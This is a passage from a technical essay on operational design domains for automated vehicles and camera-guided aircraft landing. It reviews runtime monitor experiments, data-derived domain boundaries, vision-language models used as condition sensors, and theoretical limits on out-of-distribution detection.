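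That does make the list finite and complete, which no list of situations has been. A collision with a wardrobe goes under "other", as does a collision with anything nobody has yet imagined. But the developer still has to show that "other" incidents are rare enough. Unseen conditions now make the frequency of incidents uncertain rather than the list incomplete, and even a rough estimate of frequency can be useful.

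Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren (2025), in *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems*, combine the risk norm with the 2020 exit strategies. One of their goals is to keep the vehicle within its ODD. They concede that the triggers will sometimes fail to predict an exit, so the vehicle must then quickly detect that it is outside and respond. They say the remaining risk "will always be present" but should fall as evidence accumulates.

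Gyllenhammar and colleagues say developers can account for rare events by collecting data on how often events occur, which does not require running the automated system, and by studying crash statistics to find events that a simulation might omit. Some rare events "are yet to happen", but the researchers expect this approach to give a good bound on the probability of such events. They also explicitly assume that developers have properly considered all statistically relevant adverse events.

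Crash statistics work well for the deer, because human drivers cover vastly more kilometres than any test fleet and their collisions with deer leave records. The statistics are less useful for scenes that people handle easily. Koopman slowed down for the dog on the invisible leash, so there was no crash to record, but an automated vehicle might have driven between the dog and its owner. A bound derived from human crashes can therefore miss events that are difficult only for machines.

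Data from the automated fleet can correct some of this. Gyllenhammar and colleagues want developers to keep collecting operational data to confirm or reject their models, but these corrections come between software versions rather than during a drive. By their argument, anomaly detection is needed during the drive, and they list it among the open research gaps. Learned monitors are one candidate, if their error rates are low enough.

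Weiss, Zeller and colleagues (2024) address the completeness of the ODD in *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain*. Like Hawkins, they treat an inadequate definition as a safety concern for the whole development process. Their method for defining the ODD and maintaining it during development produces evidence for its "sufficient completeness and consistency". They demonstrate the method on a fully automated railway system.

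Fraunhofer's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a related practice of keeping separate views of the conditions that are possible, those developers expect, and those the system currently supports. For the van, ice is possible all winter and likely in January, but the system doesn't support it. Comparing the views exposes that gap before the van drives on ice, so the developer can add a temperature limit or improve the van. The comparison can't reveal a condition that is missing from all three views.

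"Sufficient" is a weaker claim than "complete", but easier to defend. An assessor can then ask where the developers looked, how often they still find new conditions, and how much harm a missed one could do. Good answers are easier to give for a railway or an airport people mover than for the delivery van, which shares its street with the fishmonger.

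## Runtime monitors for aircraft that land by camera

A vehicle can check its position on a map and the time on a clock, but it has to sense fog, ice and anything unexpected as it moves. It often does this with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from written rules. Developers describe the ODD in human terms such as fog, dusk or runway type, but the network receives each image only as an array of numbers. The word "fog" covers an enormous number of arrays, and nothing guarantees that the ones on which the network fails are the ones people would call foggy.

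Ryan and McDermid argued in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024) that relying too heavily on the human description of the operating domain leads to false confidence. With ordinary machinery, engineers can build a part to work within a temperature range, and a simple sensor shows when the temperature leaves that range. A human operator also understands the surroundings much as the designers do, and can step in. Ryan and McDermid think that neither safeguard carries over to autonomous systems that use machine learning. In a mild example they give, an object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. They also cite the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle and lost the information about the pedestrian's path.

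Because the ODD description guides both the training data and the tests, developers trust a network that passes tests in rain, at dusk and on bends, even if its weak spots follow none of those categories. Ryan and McDermid argue that tightening the description or adding edge cases would then at best "plug a few more holes". They would rather probe the trained network to find out where it works, describe the gaps in terms that safety engineers can use, and retrain only when a gap is serious and no other measure deals with it better. Retraining can move the gaps, so the safety analysis may have to start again. They admit that they don't know how feasible this approach is, and they offer no experiment. The human description is still useful, since a daylight limit keeps night-time images away from a network regardless of how it works internally.

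*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector for the European market to distinguish three causes of failure. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the training data may have contained too few pictures of it for the network to learn it. The network may also miss some other European sign because the training settings that gave the best overall score worked poorly for that sign. An ODD monitor would give no warning of the last two failures, because both signs are inside the ODD.

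### Three kinds of monitor

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares several monitors on one aviation task. The paper also explains why a better-written specification won't remove the mismatch. Engineers mostly turn to machine learning when they can't fully specify the domain, because a network can learn from examples what nobody can state as rules. If somebody could write down which arrays of pixels contain a runway, the aircraft wouldn't need a network to find it. The premise that engineers can specify the domain is therefore weakest for the learned components the monitor is meant to protect. It is stronger for the aircraft as a whole, because engineers can write down its position, speed and weather limits.

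Dario and colleagues divide monitors by what they look for:

- An ODD monitor checks the written limits, often using sensors other than the camera. It usually consists of rules, which engineers can verify.
- An out-of-distribution monitor compares the input with the training data and rejects images that differ too much.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular network is making a mistake, either in its internal values or in its output.

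A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer. Nobody can determine it exactly, because that would require knowing the right answer for every possible input. The idea comes from earlier work by Joris Guerin, one of the team, who pointed out that a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. Many published "out-of-distribution detectors" are model-scope monitors under this division, because they read a network's internal values. An unusual internal value may come from a strange image or from a poor interpretation of an ordinary one, and we can't tell which from the value alone.

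In the restricted-domain reply, the ODD monitor covers only the ways of leaving the domain that somebody has described. A developer who excludes every untested kind of scene also needs an out-of-distribution monitor. The model-scope monitor safeguards the coverage premise, because it can catch errors while the aircraft is still inside the domain.

### The landing experiment

The task is to find the runway in a picture taken during the approach, so that other software can calculate the aircraft's position. This is a much narrower domain than a street. Six numbers describe the aircraft's position and orientation, and the written ODD limits all of them. For example, the distance to the runway must be between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres. The runway must also have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

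The images come from LARD, a public dataset for this task, which contains 12,212 training images generated with Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues kept the 64 per cent that satisfied the geometric limits. They trained a small version of the object detector YOLOv5 on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others. Images of the same runway are so alike that splitting them between the two sets would have inflated the detector's validation results. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 more runways.

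The monitors were deliberately simple:

- The ODD monitor checked only the six numbers for position and tilt, because the dataset has no information about weather or light.
- The out-of-distribution monitor measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). It rejected an image if any of these fell in the extreme tails of the training data.
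- The model-scope monitor stored the ranges of internal values that accompanied correct detections in training, and rejected detections that fell outside them.

An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or marked one where there was none. A predicted rectangle matched the true one if the area they shared was at least 70% of the area they covered together, which is stricter than the usual 50%. All figures in the table are percentages of the 2,212 test images.

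| Monitors | Wrong and rejected ("safety gain") | Wrong but accepted ("residual hazard") | Right but rejected ("availability cost") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Out-of-distribution and model scope | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
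| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on one image in five. The strict overlap rule and the small detector may explain part of this, but the narrow domain didn't make errors rare. The three monitors together caught about half the errors.

The monitors mostly caught different errors. Their separate gains add up to 12.7, not far above the joint gain of 9.7. The overlaps in the table imply that for about three-quarters of the errors caught, only one monitor rejected the image. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other.

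The result looks weaker when compared with chance. Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8 per cent of the images and caught errors in 9.7 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught errors in 8.2 per cent. Among the images the monitors accepted, the error rate was still 17.7 per cent. The model-scope monitor did best, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection at the same rate (4.0 against 2.1 per cent of all images). The ODD monitor (4.6 against 4.1) and the out-of-distribution monitor (4.1 against 3.9) barely beat chance. Three random monitors would also catch mostly different errors, so the small overlap is little evidence by itself that the monitors work well.

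The detector was wrong on about 22 per cent of the images outside the ODD's geometric limits and about 20 per cent of those inside, so its error rate hardly changed across the written boundary. This supports Ryan and McDermid, at least for a boundary defined by position and tilt. A defender of ODD monitors could answer that they are meant to keep an aircraft from relying on a network in conditions for which nobody has gathered evidence, not to predict errors. Rejecting an image can serve that purpose even if the network would have got it right.

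### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues corrupted the same test images in five ways, each at three strengths, but didn't change the position data. The ODD monitor therefore couldn't detect any of the corruptions, even though the written ODD excludes fog. The table shows some of the results, again as percentages of all images.

| Corruption | Wrong without a monitor | Errors caught, out-of-distribution | Right but rejected, out-of-distribution | Errors caught, model scope |
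| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog, strongest | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 |
| Random noise, weakest | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 |
| Random noise, strongest | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 |

The weakest noise caused more errors than the strongest fog. A pilot would probably worry about the fog and barely notice the speckle. The fog here is only an image filter, and the strength scales for fog and noise aren't physically comparable. Still, the result fits Ryan and McDermid's warning against assuming that what is hard for people is hard for a network.

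The out-of-distribution monitor scored perfectly on the strongest noise because it rejected every image, which is a sensible response to a broken camera. In the strongest fog it rejected almost 95 per cent of the images, although the detector was right on about 71 per cent. Dario and colleagues accept losing correct detections in this way because such corruptions are rare in practice. The monitor missed about 85 per cent of the errors caused by medium frosted-glass blur, presumably because the blur left the four measured properties within their usual ranges.

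The model-scope monitor was the best of the three on clean images, but with the strongest noise it missed 94 per cent of the errors. It depends on the network that the noise disrupts. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before the model-scope monitor makes finer distinctions. They also conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

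They judged each image separately, whereas a real approach produces a stream of images. A system could respond only after several rejections in a row, which would remove isolated false alarms. But successive images of one runway look much alike, so an error or a false alarm on one is likely to recur on the next.

### A domain drawn from recorded data

If people can't describe the domain in the network's terms, they might derive it from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point whose coordinates are measurements such as altitude and speed. Their method runs as follows:

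1. Label the records as inside or outside the domain, set some of the inside records aside, and merge duplicates among the rest.
2. Centre a bell-shaped function on each remaining inside record. Its value *αᵢ(x)* is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Records with close neighbours get wide functions, and isolated records get narrow ones.
3. Combine the functions into one score for any condition *x*: *α(x)* = 1 − (1 − *α₁(x)*)(1 − *α₂(x)*) … (1 − *α_N(x)*).
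4. If a record from outside the domain scores above a fixed ceiling, narrow the function that contributes most to its score. Repeat until every outside record is below the ceiling.
5. Choose a threshold from the inside records set aside at the start, so that no more than a chosen share of inside conditions should fall below it. A condition belongs to the domain if its score reaches the threshold.

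If two nearby records each contribute 0.6, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition whose only neighbour contributes 0.1 scores 0.1.

A simpler way to derive a domain is to draw the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the records. But the hull also includes combinations nobody has recorded. Christensen and colleagues compared the two methods on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, after cutting one region out of the domain. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of test points from that region. Their method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent once it had examples from the region labelled as outside.

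They also validated the method on artificial domains with known boundaries and on the full collision-avoidance data, which has 622,110 records for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. They set the threshold so that the method would wrongly exclude at most 10 per cent of conditions inside the domain. More than 99 per cent of the test points it accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59 per cent of the inside points in the vertical case and 46 per cent in the horizontal one, because the records didn't cover large parts of the domain. The 10 per cent limit applies to conditions that resemble the records, and many test points didn't.

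The method thus treats a region far from any data as outside, which is a numerical form of the restrictive default. This is cautious, but it excludes good conditions that nobody happened to record. Near the records the risk is the opposite, because the method may count an unsafe region as inside if it has no outside examples there. Christensen and colleagues state that the derived domain reflects where data are dense, not what is safe. They haven't tested what happens when labels are wrong or when conditions in service differ from those during development.

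Somebody also has to choose the coordinates. The method can show that low altitude and high speed never occurred together, even if no expert thought to write that down, but it can't detect a condition that none of the coordinates measures, such as the wardrobe in the shuttle's lane.

A neural network that processes the whole image might detect the wardrobe. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their comparison because a learned detector needs its own training, assurance and ODD. A developer who uses one network to monitor another therefore has to answer the open-world argument again for the monitor.

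### Experiments for road vehicles

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, combine the written conditions with estimates of a neural network's uncertainty. Their example is a car that parks itself after the driver gets out. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace it back to measurable causes such as dim light, fog or speed. They put these causes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, along with how well the training data cover the relevant scenes and how uncertain the detector is. To estimate the detector's uncertainty, they run it several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its outputs vary. When the car senses rain, the software enters rain into the Bayesian network as a fact and recalculates its confidence.

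This gives a graded answer, so rain and dim light together can lower the confidence even if each is within its own limit. The answer depends on probabilities that experts supply at the start and can later refine with data. The work is a proof of concept.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also let a program learn sharper ODD limits from simulated drives. If their fog variable means visibility in metres throughout, as it does in their list of attributes, one learned rule puts a fast car in heavy rain outside the domain when visibility is better than about 2.6 kilometres, and inside when it is worse. No engineer would have written that rule, and one can't tell by reading it whether it comes from having too few simulated drives of that kind or reflects something real about the detector.

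Other researchers use vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture in words. A developer could add a condition to the monitor by adding a phrase, without training a new detector. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four of these models as "ODD sensors". The team, most of whom work at Volkswagen, collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, weather and problems such as hard-to-read signs. They measured recall, here the share of photographs for which the model named the labelled condition.

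Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 73 per cent, GPT-4o 72, Llama 4 Maverick 67 and Molmo-72B 45. For weather alone, Llama 4 Maverick was best at 77 per cent. The wording of the request made a large difference. GPT-4o reached only 40 per cent when it had to choose from one long list, but did far better when the researchers divided the list among five "experts", each with definitions and reasoning steps to follow. Asking it to identify the type of road first and then look only for conditions that fit that type cut recall to 22 per cent, because a mistake about the road made the later answers wrong too.

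Ünal and colleagues consider 73 per cent insufficient for a monitor that works alone on board, though good enough to help people audit a route beforehand. Most of the photographs show daytime scenes, and the team left out pedestrians and vehicles. Each photograph had only one label, so the team couldn't count false reports. On another dataset with fewer and more common categories, recall rose to 91–98 per cent, but 18–54 per cent of the reports were false. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher, but even a perfect score would cover only the 232 conditions on the list.

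These models seem better suited to categories than to measurements. *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes a system in which a model sorts each camera image into one of 54 combinations of road surface, weather, time of day and lighting, and other software uses the result to set the car's safety limits. The designers chose categories because such models are less reliable at predicting precise numbers. Such a model might do well at recognizing a wet road, but checking an ODD limit of 2.5 millimetres of rain per hour needs another method.

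Even classifying a scene as rainy can be difficult. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), a small model correctly classified all the snowy highway scenes and over 90 per cent of the clear ones, but it classified some rainy scenes as clear when the visual signs of rain were faint. If a vehicle's ODD excluded rain, each of those errors would be a failure to detect that it had left the ODD.

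### What each error costs

Vehicles rarely leave their ODD, so even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose the vehicles in a fleet leave their ODD 100 times per million kilometres, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of these exits and gives one false alarm per 1,000 km. Over a million kilometres, it detects 95 exits, misses five and gives 1,000 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its 1,095 alarms are false.

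One false alarm per 1,000 km is a demanding target. A vehicle takes 20 hours to cover that distance at 50 km/h, so a monitor that decides once a second makes 72,000 decisions. The model-scope monitor in the landing experiment rejected about 8 per cent of the images that the detector got right. At that rate, a monitor would reject about 6,000 good images in 1,000 km. The tasks are different, and a vehicle could wait for several rejections in a row before reacting, but if it has left its domain, it travels another 14 metres outside it for every second it waits.

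After a missed exit, the vehicle keeps driving in conditions where nobody has shown it to be safe. Ünal and colleagues add that the system could switch itself on in such conditions. Often the conditions will cause no problem, just as the landing detector still found most runways in fog. When they do cause one, the safety case has no evidence that the vehicle can deal with it.

A false alarm triggers an unnecessary fallback, such as a stop in the lane. Ünal and colleagues point out that stopping in dense traffic is itself a hazard. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 200 km a day would have 200 false alarms a day and one missed exit. Remote assistants who check every alarm would find that nine out of ten are false, and they may get used to dismissing alarms.

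Making the monitor more sensitive reduces missed exits but increases false alarms. Suppose a new setting detects 99 per cent of exits but gives five times as many false alarms. Per million kilometres, the developer avoids four missed exits and accepts 4,000 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if a missed exit does, on average, more than 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. A shuttle at 15 km/h can usually stop with little harm, so its developer might choose the more sensitive setting. An aircraft on its final approach can't stop, so it has to respond to an alarm by climbing away and trying again or by landing by other means.

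The developer also has to establish that the detection rate is 95 per cent. If the monitor detects 95 out of 100 recorded exits, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 89 to 98 per cent, so the monitor could miss between about two and eleven exits per million kilometres. Collecting those 100 exits takes a million kilometres of driving at the assumed rate. The sample also includes only exits that somebody recognised and recorded. The detection rate for kinds of exit that nobody has recorded could be much lower, and there are mathematical limits on what a detector can learn about them from training data.

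## Theorems on whether out-of-distribution detection can be learned

If nobody has listed a way of leaving the domain, a monitor must learn to recognise it from data recorded inside the domain. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm can do this in general, but that some can if the developer may make assumptions about what lies outside the domain. The theorems concern what can be learned from any training data, not just data from vehicles, whereas the landing experiment measured how often particular monitors err.

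### The learning problem

During training, a detector receives only inside inputs, drawn independently from one distribution. In use, it receives a mixture in which a share *π* comes from a second distribution that contributed nothing to the training data. The developer knows neither *π* nor the second distribution. The detector has to accept the inside inputs and reject the others. (Fang and colleagues also have it sort the inside inputs into classes, which exit detection doesn't need.)

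For a detector *h*, let *R*ᵢₙ(*h*) be the share of inside inputs that it wrongly rejects, and *R*ₒᵤₜ(*h*) the share of outside inputs that it wrongly accepts. For an ODD monitor, these are the rates of false exits and missed exits. The overall risk is

*R*(*h*) = (1 − *π*) *R*ᵢₙ(*h*) + *π* *R*ₒᵤₜ(*h*)

Call one inside distribution, one outside distribution and a value of *π* a world. Detection is learnable for a collection of worlds if some algorithm *A* satisfies, in every one of them,

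E[*R*(*A*(*S*))] − inf *R*(*h*) ≤ *ε*(*n*), where *ε*(*n*) → 0 as *n* grows

Here *S* is a training set of *n* inside examples, E is the average over possible training sets, and inf *R*(*h*) is the lowest risk that the chosen type of detector could reach in that world. The same algorithm, given only inside data, has to do well whatever the outside data is. Ordinary supervised learning is easier because the training set contains examples of every class.

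### Why one detector can't suit every outside

Suppose a shuttle's camera can distinguish only dull roads from shiny ones, and each occurs half the time inside the domain. In one town, the condition outside the domain is black ice, which looks shiny. In another, it is blown sand, which looks dull. The training data are the same in both towns because they contain neither ice nor sand.

If half of all inputs in use come from outside, the best detector for the icy town rejects shiny roads, the best detector for the sandy town rejects dull roads, and each is wrong a quarter of the time in its own town. But any single detector's error rates in the two towns add up to 100 per cent, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them, however much inside data it learns from.

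The towns have this problem because outside inputs can look the same as inside ones. Fang and colleagues prove that such overlap makes detection unlearnable whenever the detector type is flexible enough to classify either all inside inputs or all outside inputs correctly when the other kind is ignored. Their proof uses *π*, the unknown share of outside inputs. If inside and outside inputs look identical, the best policy is to accept everything when *π* is 10 per cent and to reject everything when it is 90 per cent, but an algorithm can't determine from inside data which case applies. So no algorithm works for the collection of all worlds, except in the trivial case where the detector has only one possible behaviour.

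Detection can fail even when inside and outside inputs don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives an example with whole numbers, simplified here. Inside inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000 with one missing, and every outside input is the missing number. After 499 training examples, at least 501 numbers remain unseen, including the missing one. A detector that accepts unseen numbers misses every outside input, while one that rejects them also rejects at least half of the inside numbers.

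A developer who knows that the numbers stop at 1,000 can collect 5,000 examples and then reject any number not among them, wrongly rejecting less than 1 per cent of inside inputs. If the developer doesn't know where the numbers stop, they can't set a sufficient sample size in advance, but they can keep collecting until the Good–Turing estimate shows that new numbers are rare. Garov and Chaudhuri call this weaker guarantee non-uniform learnability. They think it may help explain why detectors do better in practice than the earlier theorems suggested.

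When inputs vary continuously, even the weaker guarantee can fail. In Garov and Chaudhuri's one-dimensional example, the inside is the interval from 0 to 1 with one point removed, and the outside is that point. No finite sample is enough to identify the missing point. They show that no learning rule keeps its expected risk below *π*(1 − *π*) in every world without overlap. If a tenth of inputs come from outside, this bound is 9 per cent, only slightly below the 10 per cent risk of accepting every input. The example also disproved Fang and colleagues' conjecture that, if a perfect detector exists, any detector type that can learn from labelled examples can also learn this task.

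### What a finite feature space provides

One of Fang and colleagues' theorems concerns the feature space, the set of all inputs that the detector could receive. For standard fully connected neural networks, and for the collection of all worlds without overlap, some size of network makes detection learnable if and only if this space is finite.

This doesn't support a developer's claim that a restricted ODD is finite, because the feature space includes inputs from outside the ODD, and restricting the ODD doesn't shrink it. A camera can produce the same set of images whether its vehicle is allowed to drive on one street or everywhere. Any digital camera has a finite feature space, so a Level 5 vehicle would meet the condition as well as a campus shuttle.

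The network also needs enough capacity. When "inside" is the only known class, the available detectors must include every possible way of dividing the inputs into inside and outside, except perhaps the one that rejects everything. For ten possible inputs, that means at least 1,023 of the 1,024 divisions.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that a network of fixed capacity cannot learn detection in the collection of all worlds without overlap if the feature space has too many inputs. They measure success by how often a detector ranks a random inside input above a random outside one. Let *d* be the VC dimension of the comparisons that the network can make, which is the largest number of comparisons whose answers it can set in every possible combination. Detection is unlearnable if the feature space has at least (28*d* + 14) log(14*d*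 + 7) inputs. For *d* equal to a trillion, this is about 850 trillion inputs, which is far fewer than the number of possible one-megapixel greyscale images.

If there are few possible inputs, a detector can memorise the ones that occur inside the domain. It accepts any input that occurred in training and rejects everything else. It never misses an exit if no input can occur both inside and outside the domain, and its false exits decline as training data accumulate. If there are *m* possible inputs and *n* independent examples, the expected share of inside inputs that it still rejects is at most about *m*/(2.72*n*). For the 48 combinations of attribute values on the town shuttle's loop, about 1,800 independent examples bring this share below 1 per cent. For one-megapixel greyscale images, *m* is a number with more than two million digits.

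The 48 combinations are few enough to memorise, but they have the other problem, overlap, because a wardrobe in the lane doesn't change any attribute value. The developer can reduce the overlap by recording more about each scene, but every added measurement multiplies the number of possible inputs. A description detailed enough to show that the vehicle has left the domain has far too many possible inputs to memorise.

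### Assumptions about the outside

Detection becomes learnable if the developer can assume that every outside input is more than some distance *τ* from every inside one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. Garov and Chaudhuri show that a sample size fixed in advance is enough if the inside region also has a bounded size. Fang and colleagues had a similar result for bounded feature spaces, which can contain infinitely many inputs, so learnability doesn't generally require the number of inputs to be finite.

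The sample may have to be large. If the inside fills the whole range of 12 measurements, each from 0 to 1, and *τ* is 0.1, covering it takes at least 750 billion examples. Real data usually fill much less of the range. A more basic difficulty is that there is often no gap between inputs inside an ODD and those outside it. The shuttle's domain includes rain at 2.4 mm/h but not at 2.6 mm/h. The dog on the invisible leash looked almost like a dog without one. Fang and colleagues leave open when detection is feasible for outside inputs that closely resemble inside ones.

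Other positive results depend on assumptions that are also hard to check on a street:

- Fang and colleagues consider worlds in which no possible input is arbitrarily rare. A heavy tail of rare events violates this.
- They also consider a finite number of possible inside distributions, since developers have only a few datasets. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each inside distribution, one detector can come close to the best possible result both on the inside and on every outside that might accompany it. Checking this requires knowing the possible outsides.
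- Garov and Chaudhuri consider inside regions without dents or holes. The convex hull of the training data then never includes an outside input. The assumption was false for Christensen and colleagues' aircraft domain, which had a region cut out of it.

A developer can also train the detector on auxiliary examples from outside the domain, chosen to stand in for those it will meet. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) describes this method, outlier exposure, as a way to weaken the strong conditions in Fang and colleagues' theorems. *ATOM* (2020) had already shown that, for one statistical model with *D* dimensions, the method can reduce the number of in-domain examples needed from the order of *D*^(3/4) to the order of √*D*. For 10,000 dimensions, that is a reduction from 1,000 to 100, ignoring constants. But in this setting, *ATOM*'s theorem also requires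 a number of auxiliary examples that grows exponentially with √*D*.

The auxiliary outliers used in training also have to resemble the real ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) derives an upper bound on the detector's error that includes a term for the shift between the two. Collecting more outliers of the same kind doesn't remove that term. If a shuttle trained to reject snow also does well on slush, as it may, that is little evidence that it will detect the wardrobe.

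*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a further limit for detectors that keep adapting during use without labels showing which inputs were outside. Suppose 145 of a shuttle's last 1,000 images are unusually dark, and the developer allows false alarms on at most 5 per cent of inside images. If all 145 are inside images darkened by autumn light, the detector may flag only 50 of them. If 100 of them instead come from a lens that is clouding over, but look the same as the autumn images, the detector can't single them out and catches at most 34.5 of the 100 on average. In general, with a false-alarm limit *f* and a share *π* of outliers, the detection rate can't reliably exceed *f*/(*π* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

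### Detectors that answer a different question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that what most detectors measure does not establish whether an input comes from a new source. These detectors reuse a network trained to tell known classes apart. Some measure whether the network's internal values are unusual, and others measure whether its choice among the known labels is uncertain.

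In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector based on the network's internal values ranked images of the trained classes as more familiar than dogs only 53.7 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. The researchers also tested confidence-based detectors on 14 image networks, with thresholds set to accept 95 per cent of in-distribution images. On average, the detectors accepted more than 60 per cent of out-of-distribution images. Detection improved slowly with network size, and the largest network in the scaling tests still had more than 5 per cent error that no method reading its internal values could remove.

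Modelling the inside data accurately doesn't solve the problem either. In Li and colleagues' example, inside values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and outside values follow one of the same width centred on 2. An accurate model of the inside assigns lower likelihood to values farther from 0 in either direction. It gives an inside value a higher likelihood than an outside one about 86 per cent of the time. A deliberately wrong model, centred far to the left, assigns lower likelihood to larger values and ranks the pair correctly 92 per cent of the time. If the outside were centred on −2, though, the wrong model would be correct only 8 per cent of the time.

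Li and colleagues don't consider the task inherently hopeless, since a dog can be distinguished from a truck. They think the most natural fix is to train the network with an extra class for "anything else". They tried this with keyboards and porcupines as inside data and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". The network recognised bottles and cans as outside but did badly on hamsters and mice. They also note that a representative set of outside inputs may be unrealistic when those inputs are different each time, as in autonomous driving. Their conclusion here is similar to that of Fang and colleagues, because both approaches need information about the outside that inside data don't contain.

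### Listed and unlisted conditions

These theorems don't apply to a thermometer that checks a lower ODD limit of 4 °C, because an engineer can take measurements on both sides of the limit and doesn't have to infer anything about an unknown outside. The engineer can test the thermometer in a cold chamber and a warm one, and compare it with a reference instrument to find its error. If the error is at most half a degree, the vehicle can treat any reading below 4.5 °C as an exit from the ODD. Calibrated checks of position, time and speed have the same advantage.

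Some listed conditions, such as temporary lane markings, require a trained network. The developer can collect pictures of temporary and ordinary markings and train the network on both. The network will make mistakes, and the collection may lack some kinds of marking, but this is ordinary supervised learning, so the usual guarantees apply if the markings on the road resemble those in the collection.

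For a condition that nobody listed, the developer has neither a calibrated instrument nor examples. Recognising an exit from the ODD is formally an open-world task because data from inside the ODD are compatible with many possible distributions outside it, and a detector that works for one can fail on another. A narrower ODD can make the inside data denser, which reduces false reports of an exit, but it provides no information about what lies outside.

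The theorems don't show that a particular monitor will fail on a particular street. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that worst-case analysis lets an adversary choose the world, and that average-case results might be more favourable. No adversary chooses the unexpected events that a town's shuttle meets. But a developer who relies on the average case is making an assumption about the outside, and has to support it in the safety case with evidence that doesn't come from the inside data.

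### Requiring evidence of being inside

The developer can design the monitor to require positive evidence that the vehicle is inside its domain and to treat everything else as an exit. This applies the restrictive default while the vehicle drives. Garov and Chaudhuri define the most cautious version, in which the detector considers every world that could have produced its training data and accepts an input only if that input is inside the domain in all of them.

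Such a detector never misses an exit, provided the real world is among those it allows for. But if the developer assumes only that inside and outside don't overlap, the detector can accept only exact repeats of its training examples. Exact repeats almost never occur with continuous measurements, so it rejects practically every input from inside the domain.

Stronger assumptions don't always help. Suppose the inside region is a disc, with 99 per cent of inputs on its rim and the rest in its interior. The convex hull of any finite sample touches the rim only at the sampled points, so a detector that accepts only the hull rejects at least 99 per cent of inside inputs, however many examples it has. Real data are rarely this extreme, but the share of inside inputs rejected can still be high, as it was for the aircraft domain that Christensen and colleagues derived from recorded data.

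Even perfect recognition of known scenes leaves some false exits, because harmless new things keep appearing. Suppose the Good–Turing estimate from a shuttle's log is that one scene in 500 will be of a new kind, and the shuttle meets 100 scenes on each loop. A monitor that accepts only known kinds will declare an exit about once every five loops, even if the new scene is only a balloon caught in a hedge. More logged driving reduces this rate, though slowly if the distribution of scenes has a heavy tail, while better sensors have no effect on it.

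Errors in separate checks also add up. Suppose the monitor must confirm 50 conditions every second, and each check independently succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time when its condition holds. At least one check will then fail in about 5 per cent of the seconds spent inside the domain. The two-kilometre loop takes eight minutes at 15 km/h, so the monitor would wrongly count about 23 seconds of each loop as exits. For the monitor to average only one false exit per 100 loops, each check could fail only about once in 2.4 million times.

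Positive evidence is most practical where the inside looks nearly the same every time and a stop does little harm. On a fenced people-mover track, a laser scanner could compare the space ahead with a stored scan of the empty track, and the vehicle could stop for any difference. A town street changes too much for that, but the shuttle could require positive evidence only that the space within its stopping distance is empty. It would stop for the wardrobe, but it might still drive between the man and his dog.

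## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

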